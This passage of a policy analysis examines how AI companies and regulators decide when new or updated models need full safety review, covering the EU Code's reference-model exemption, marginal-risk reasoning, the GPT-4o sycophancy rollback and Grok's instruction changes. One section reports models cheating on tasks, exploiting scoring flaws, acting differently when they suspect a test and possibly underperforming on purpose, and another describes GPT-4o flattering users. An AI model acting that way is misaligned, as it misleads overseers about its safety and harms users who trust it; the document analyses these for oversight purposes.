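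The new model must then pass three comparisons with the reference. First, when identifying risks, the company must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on "light-weight benchmarks", which are standard tests that are quick to run. They must cover both general capabilities and those relevant to the particular risk, such as knowledge of virology. Third, the company must know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and have no other reason to think the risk is materially higher. The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

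The rule makes most sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. If the large version couldn't help a novice make a pathogen, a small one that scores lower on every test probably can't either, and outside evaluators could use their time better elsewhere. But a cheaper model may attract ten times as many users, which raises its aggregate risk without changing its benchmark scores. The Code lists the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, so a conscientious company would consider a large increase, but a careless one could overlook it because comparing scores doesn't reveal it.

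### What the company can skip

| Requirement | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators | Waived |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Waived |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Waived if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
| Published summary of the report | Waived |
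| Risk identification, in-house testing and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable | Still required |
| Report to the AI Office, including a justification of the comparison | Still required |
| Safety measures and reports of serious incidents | Still required |

The company therefore still does most of the assessment, and the exemption mainly spares it outside scrutiny. The waiver of six-monthly updates probably matters least, because those updates apply only to a company's most capable models, and a model no more capable than an older one is seldom one of them.

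The developer decides whether its own model qualifies. The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code doesn't require the Office to approve the comparison first. Like companies that classify their own systems under Article 6(3), the developer has to write down its reasons, but an official might not read them critically.

A reference model can later lose its status, for example if the company discovers that it is more dangerous than anyone thought. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time if the newer model shares the older one's fault. The Code can require some action sooner, because it lists a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a report, and it doesn't allow a company to keep offering a model whose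 risks the company finds unacceptable. But those duties depend on the company's own reassessment, and the company can still delay the outside evaluation.

No company appears to have announced that it has used the rule. This doesn't show that companies ignore it, because the rule waives, among other requirements, the published summary where they might have disclosed using it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe or safer models in an example safety framework for companies to adapt (METR, 2025).

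The rule could become more important as the number of covered models grows. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The Code's drafters assumed the safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to narrow the definition of a model that poses systemic risk. If it doesn't, many companies will have covered models that are well behind the most advanced ones, and will have an older model to compare them with.

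### How small increases add up

The Code lets a company disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but it gives no figure for "minor". Suppose a company treats anything up to 2% as minor and compares each new model with the one before. Because the increases compound, the tenth new model could be about 22% more capable than the original. By the 35th, capability could have doubled, although no single comparison showed more than a 2% increase.

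A fixed reference prevents this. If the company compares all ten models with the original, the first one that exceeds the original's risk by more than 2% needs the full assessment.

A 2% increase in a score can also mean a much larger increase in risk. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack about 12% of the time. If its per-step success rate rises by 2%, to 91.8%, it completes the attack about 18% of the time, an increase of roughly half. A quick benchmark of separate questions resembles the individual steps more than the whole attack, so it could make the increase in risk look negligible.

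Measurement error makes small differences between models hard to detect. If two models each answer about 70% of 500 questions correctly, random variation alone gives the difference between their scores a 95% margin of nearly plus or minus 6 percentage points. The margin is usually narrower if both models answer the same questions. With separate sets of questions, reducing it to 1 point would take about 16,000 questions for each model, which is too many for a light-weight test. The Code's requirement of a safety margin should mean that a company with a noisy test requires its new model to score clearly below the reference model, but a company could instead treat every difference within the noise as negligible.

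The Code probably doesn't allow a chain of comparisons. Suppose model A has completed the full assessment, model B skips the outside evaluation because it is similar to A, and the company now wants to use B as the reference for model C. Because B came out after the Code's publication, it must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". It probably hasn't, because if A loses its status as a reference model, the European Commission requires the company to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for B, which implies that parts of it are unfinished until then.

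A company could reply that the requirement for outside evaluation contains its own exception for similarly safe models, so B has completed everything required. The appendix doesn't expressly rule this out. But under the Code's own terms, signatories should interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A chain in which outsiders tested only the first model would defeat that purpose, so the better reading is that the Code forbids such chains. Adding a sentence to the appendix that expressly forbids them would settle the matter.

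Even without chains, the reference can become more dangerous over time, because a company can put a more capable model through the full assessment and then use it as the reference for others. This is less worrying than a chain, because outsiders will normally have tested each new reference and the company must have judged its total risk acceptable, not just the increase over the last model. But the company writes its own criteria for that judgment.

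US medical-device law shows how long a chain of comparisons can grow. A manufacturer can sell many kinds of device without directly proving them safe and effective if it shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The older device may have reached the market in the same way, and the chain can go back to devices that were sold before Congress changed the law in May 1976 and whose safety the FDA had never systematically assessed. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one metal-on-metal artificial hip, the DePuy ASR, back through dozens of devices and more than five decades. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

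An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 2011 that the FDA couldn't turn this procedure into a real assessment of safety as long as it rested on equivalence to earlier devices. The FDA does at least examine each claim of equivalence before the device goes on sale, which is more than the Code requires of the AI Office.

### Comparing a model with what anyone can download

The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, including one released by another company. Parameters are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The requirements include encrypting the parameters and checking the backgrounds of staff who can access them. A thief gains little by stealing a model when a more capable one is free, so the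 exemption saves companies money on security measures that would provide almost no protection.

Unlike the reference model, the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe. If a developer publishes a model that can help make a nerve agent, every company with a weaker model becomes exempt, even if its model can help make one too. It's also unclear whether "inferior" capabilities describes a model that is worse than the downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing proteins, which would still make it worth stealing for someone interested in biological weapons.

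The security requirements cover theft and also include checks for tampering with a model's training data. Someone who corrupted a model that millions of people use could do a great deal of harm, even if a better free model existed.

### Marginal risk in Anthropic's policy

The security exemption is a narrow use of *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds to what other available systems already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows the same reasoning in decisions about whether to develop or release a model. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

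Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It justifies changing course by arguing that society's safety depends on the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI development moves, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

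The policy sets conditions for using this argument. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits going ahead would bring, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's February version by the research organisation GovAI, points out that this lets Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high while proceeding anyway.

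Normally the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must also explicitly approve it. This is a real check because it moves the decision beyond the executives who run the business. But the policy doesn't define a major role, and the executives who draft and approve the report are well placed to describe the role as minor. Relying on marginal risk also doesn't by itself require an outside reviewer, though the Trust can request one.

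Marginal-risk reasoning is strongest when one model can substitute for another. A criminal who can already get instructions for a cyberattack from one chatbot gains little from a second chatbot that gives the same instructions. The reasoning is weaker when the danger is that a model itself behaves badly. If a rival's AI agents might sabotage the companies that use them, that doesn't make Anthropic's agents any less likely to do so, and the two risks add up.

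Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9% a year. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would only reduce this to 3.9%. If all five rely on that argument, the risk stays at 4.9%, although withdrawing all five models would eliminate it. Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are unavoidable only from the point of view of one company. If Anthropic were one of the five, the other four could describe its risk in the same way.

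The total can also rise. If two rivals take turns releasing models, and each accepts 2% more risk than the other's latest model poses, the risk will be 22% higher after ten releases, just as in a chain of comparisons within one company, because neither rival has a fixed reference to return to. This baseline has the same flaw as the relative standard in research ethics, and the companies that compare their models with it helped set it.

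Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company has a clear lead with a model capable enough to automate AI research, it promises to delay development or release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match their precautions or delay. The marginal-risk argument would be hardest to make in these cases anyway. The promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case the marginal-risk argument was designed for.

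Marginal-risk reasoning permits a company to release a model but does not require it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained the company's thinking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down and proposes legislation to pace them all. A pause in general release is a much smaller step than a pause in development, but it tests the policy's argument, because if Anthropic's competitors follow, their risks were more avoidable than the argument assumes.

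### Models that suspect a test

Appendix 2 lets a company skip outside evaluators partly because its new model did no better than an old one on light benchmarks. This is risky if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Evaluators often find out that a model suspects a test by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. If that reasoning becomes less informative, they will find it harder to tell whether a good result came from a model that was trying to pass.

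Models sometimes seem to act differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs linking awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how the model's choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the audits made it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

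A small experiment shows how this could distort a comparison between an old model and a new one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a task where they could cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
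| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated about three-fifths as often as the older one without the line, and about an eighth as often with it. Fable 5.2 does seem to be an improvement on this task, but a reviewer who saw only the labelled test would greatly overestimate the improvement. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports the effect of the line on one task only. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the scoring of a separate programming task that wasn't designed as a trap.

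The comparison between the two models is still fair if recognising a test affects both equally, but not if the newer model is better at recognising tests, as one would expect when models become more capable.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. So a new model might wrongly pass or fail a comparison with an older one because the two guessed the test's purpose differently. A company can't correct for this by adjusting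 every score by a fixed amount.

These results mostly concern honesty and caution, whereas the benchmarks in Appendix 2 measure capability. A model could distort a capability score by deliberately doing badly, and the Code requires companies to use methods that reduce this risk. Those methods take time. The Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most full evaluations, so thoroughness is in tension with keeping the benchmark light. The appendix requires no benchmark for a model's tendencies, such as how often it cheats. A company only has to be unaware of any difference that would materially raise the risk, and it may remain unaware of one if the model recognises that it is being tested.

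As with the harm-by-harm comparison that Rid and colleagues proposed, it is therefore safer to use light tests to send a model to review than to exempt it, especially if the new model detects tests more often than the old one did. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use. This would give a company a better basis for comparison, but a new model has no record of real use until people start using it.

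## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the rules for small changes

Most changes to AI systems don't involve a new model. Companies adjust models that people already use, and they do it so often that a lighter review seems reasonable. In April 2025 OpenAI adjusted GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and encourage their bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains what the company checked and what it missed. (*Sycophancy* is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

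OpenAI had reviewed the update, and some of its testers had doubts. But none of the tests that could block the launch measured flattery, and the company expected "a fairly subtle update".

### How the update made the model flatter people

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate the result.

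The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used these ratings this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years.

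Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have caused the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user describes a bad business plan and the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one. The feedback change reduces the honest answer's lead by 1 point, the memory change by 0.7 and the new data by 0.6. A developer who tests each change separately will find the honest answer still ahead by at least a point. With all three changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 points. Training then favours the flattering answer, so the model's behaviour can change far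 more than a 0.3-point difference suggests.

### What OpenAI checked

The table summarises the checks OpenAI described in its account and what it reported about the April update.

| Check | What it covers | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
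| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to use | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Tests for severe risks | Help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers | Reserved for models that may be at the frontier |
| Red teaming | Known harms and potential new ones | Reserved for frontier models and risky new product features |

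The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for misuse by people who wanted to do harm, but the updated model was a danger to ordinary users who trusted it. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for model behavior already discouraged it.

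OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Willison considers it the biggest mistake in the affair. In OpenAI's defence, the testers' complaint was vague, and a company that held back an update for every vague complaint would release very little. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

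In November 2025, OpenAI employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for the spot check had found the model too eager to validate users, and that staff had set up a chat channel before the launch to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI described.

The trial was also a poor way to detect flattery, because people enjoy being flattered and could give a worse model a higher score for it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated the answers as better.

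OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, so a harm that affected one user in a million could have reached about 500 people.

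An everyday-risk test would probably not have stopped the update. A reviewer asked whether a subtle change in a chatbot's manner was riskier than ordinary life would almost certainly have said no, and the favourable user trial would have supported that answer.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Taken literally, this would require a full safety review for every update, which no company could manage, but OpenAI promised less than that. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a launch even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

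### What is known about the harm

OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could affect their mental health. It reported no measurements of harm. In one widely shared screenshot, ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. The screenshot doesn't show what happened next, and the user may only have been testing the model.

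Later findings concern ChatGPT or GPT-4o in general, not the few days in April. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. This count can't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but there are enough of them that a company can't treat a user who is losing touch with reality as an unlikely case.

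Lawsuits make stronger claims, which remain allegations unless a court upholds them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so the update could not have contributed to his death, whether or not GPT-4o did. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Like the Raines' suit, they mainly concern the model's design rather than a single update.

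The update clearly made GPT-4o more flattering for a few days, but nobody has shown how much harm this did. The earlier version may also have harmed people, in which case it was a poor baseline for judging the update.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A company can also change a model's behaviour without any training. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's normal review of such edits. xAI promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around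 the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI, an update to software that supplied the chatbot with instructions had accidentally restored some old ones, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions one at a time to find out which were responsible. It identified several, including instructions not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said these led Grok to echo extremist views in the surrounding posts, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

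No rule about the size of a change would have caught the May edit, because the person who made it avoided review. The remedy is a technical control, such as software that rejects any edit without a second person's approval. In July, the developers knew they were updating the software but not that the update would alter the instructions. To catch such a change, a company would have to test the model's full instructions after every software update, even one that isn't supposed to affect them. Sending the chatbot a few hundred old posts, some of them hateful, and checking its replies automatically would take little time.

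OpenAI's Sunday-night fix was also a quick edit to written instructions. Requiring a full review of every such edit would have kept the flattering model in service longer. Companies therefore need permission to make emergency repairs and review them afterwards. Restoring an earlier version is usually safer than writing new instructions because people have already used that version, though restoring it may bring back old faults.

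### When a change requires a new assessment

The European Commission's Code of Practice for the most capable models, published three months after the GPT-4o update, has the broadest trigger. A company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or the tools it can use. Further training can cause such a change. Other grounds for an update include a material change in how people use the model, a serious incident and a near miss. If the company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the change, though it can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still valid.

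The GPT-4o update involved further training and changed a propensity, so it fits the Code's examples quite well. But the Code requires action only if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the change matters, and OpenAI expected the change to be subtle. The change must also undermine the case for accepting a "systemic" risk. Manipulation is a systemic risk under the Code, but the term refers to strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and a model that agrees with everybody isn't acting strategically. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that it didn't need a new assessment.

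The Code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter checks throughout a model's life. A company chooses when to run them, such as after a certain amount of time or training, and carries out a fuller assessment if the results are worrying. The company must also report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days.

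California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer must explain in its own published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer both sets the standard and applies it. An edit to written instructions might not count, since it leaves the model unchanged.

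OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under the California law and a public summary of how it follows the EU Code. It explains when OpenAI will update its EU reports but sets no separate test for a substantially modified model in California. Its examples of what triggers an EU update are also narrower than the Code's. They include material changes in a model's capabilities through further training but don't mention propensities, where GPT-4o's fault lay. Because these are only examples, OpenAI could still reassess a model that had become more flattering. The framework also says OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. For many risks of manipulation, OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring did catch the GPT-4o fault, but only after the update had reached everyone.

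The company's older policy for severe risks is narrower still. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took its current form on 15 April 2025, nine days before the update began rolling out. It covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An unexpected increase can be discovered only by testing, so this trigger works only if OpenAI tests updates it expects to be minor. The framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

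That revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, although recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Keeping the category probably wouldn't have helped prevent the failure that followed, because tests of persuasion usually measure whether a model can change people's minds, and GPT-4o's fault was that it agreed with users too readily.

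When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical level of ability in cyberattacks.

Anthropic's policy also relies on capability. The company publishes an analysis of a newly released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A model that had only become more flattering wouldn't meet that condition. However, Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every model in public use, so the company could notice the combined effect of many small updates when preparing them. The reports focus on catastrophic risks,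 so they might not mention flattery.

OpenAI and xAI are two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI of all kinds. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until they appear, the accord gives companies no common standard for deciding which minor releases need review.

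### Approving future changes in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, handles small changes differently. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is awkward for AI software, which developers may want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it first seeks permission to sell the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without asking again.

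According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the new version, including the results each change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how one change may affect another, and their combined effect.

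For example, the plan for a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that it still detects at least 94% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy ones. (These figures are invented.) If a retrained version detects only 92%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Adding tumour detection would require a new review, because the plan didn't cover it.

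The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

Under such a plan, the company and the regulator agree on the limits before either knows what the update will be or how much the company will want to release it. Nobody then has to judge whether a particular update seems small, as they would under an everyday-risk test.

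### Would such a plan have caught the GPT-4o fault?

An FDA-style change plan probably wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had written the plan around the tests it already used. The update did generally well on those tests, so the plan would have allowed the launch. The FDA's emphasis on combined effects wouldn't have been enough either, because OpenAI did evaluate the combined model but had no launch test for sycophancy.

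A plan could have restricted the changes themselves. If it had listed the permitted reward signals and left out thumbs-up ratings, adding them would have required a new review. But user feedback is such an obvious training signal that OpenAI would probably have asked to use it, and a regulator might well have agreed.

The best chance to catch the problem would have come when an outsider read the draft plan. OpenAI's description of good behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A competent reviewer could have asked which test would detect it and learned that there was none. Adding a test then would have protected users from sycophancy in every later update made under the plan, whereas a reviewer who saw only the April update might not have thought to ask.

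A plan could also have made things worse if it had relied on a strict list of required scores, because a tester's feeling that the model was slightly off would have been ignored. The plan would need to take such doubts into account, for example by letting any two expert testers send an update to full review without having to prove that it is dangerous. They would sometimes delay a harmless update, but that seems a minor drawback for a personality change that nobody urgently needs.

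A plan for a general chatbot is much harder to write than one for an X-ray program. The FDA knows what the X-ray program is for, so it can decide which errors matter and how many to allow. ChatGPT has no single purpose, and its uses change without any action by OpenAI. The company said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. A plan approved at GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 might therefore have required thorough tests for the wrong uses. It would need an expiry date or a condition like the one in the EU Code, under which a material change in how people use a model can require a new assessment even if the company has changed nothing.
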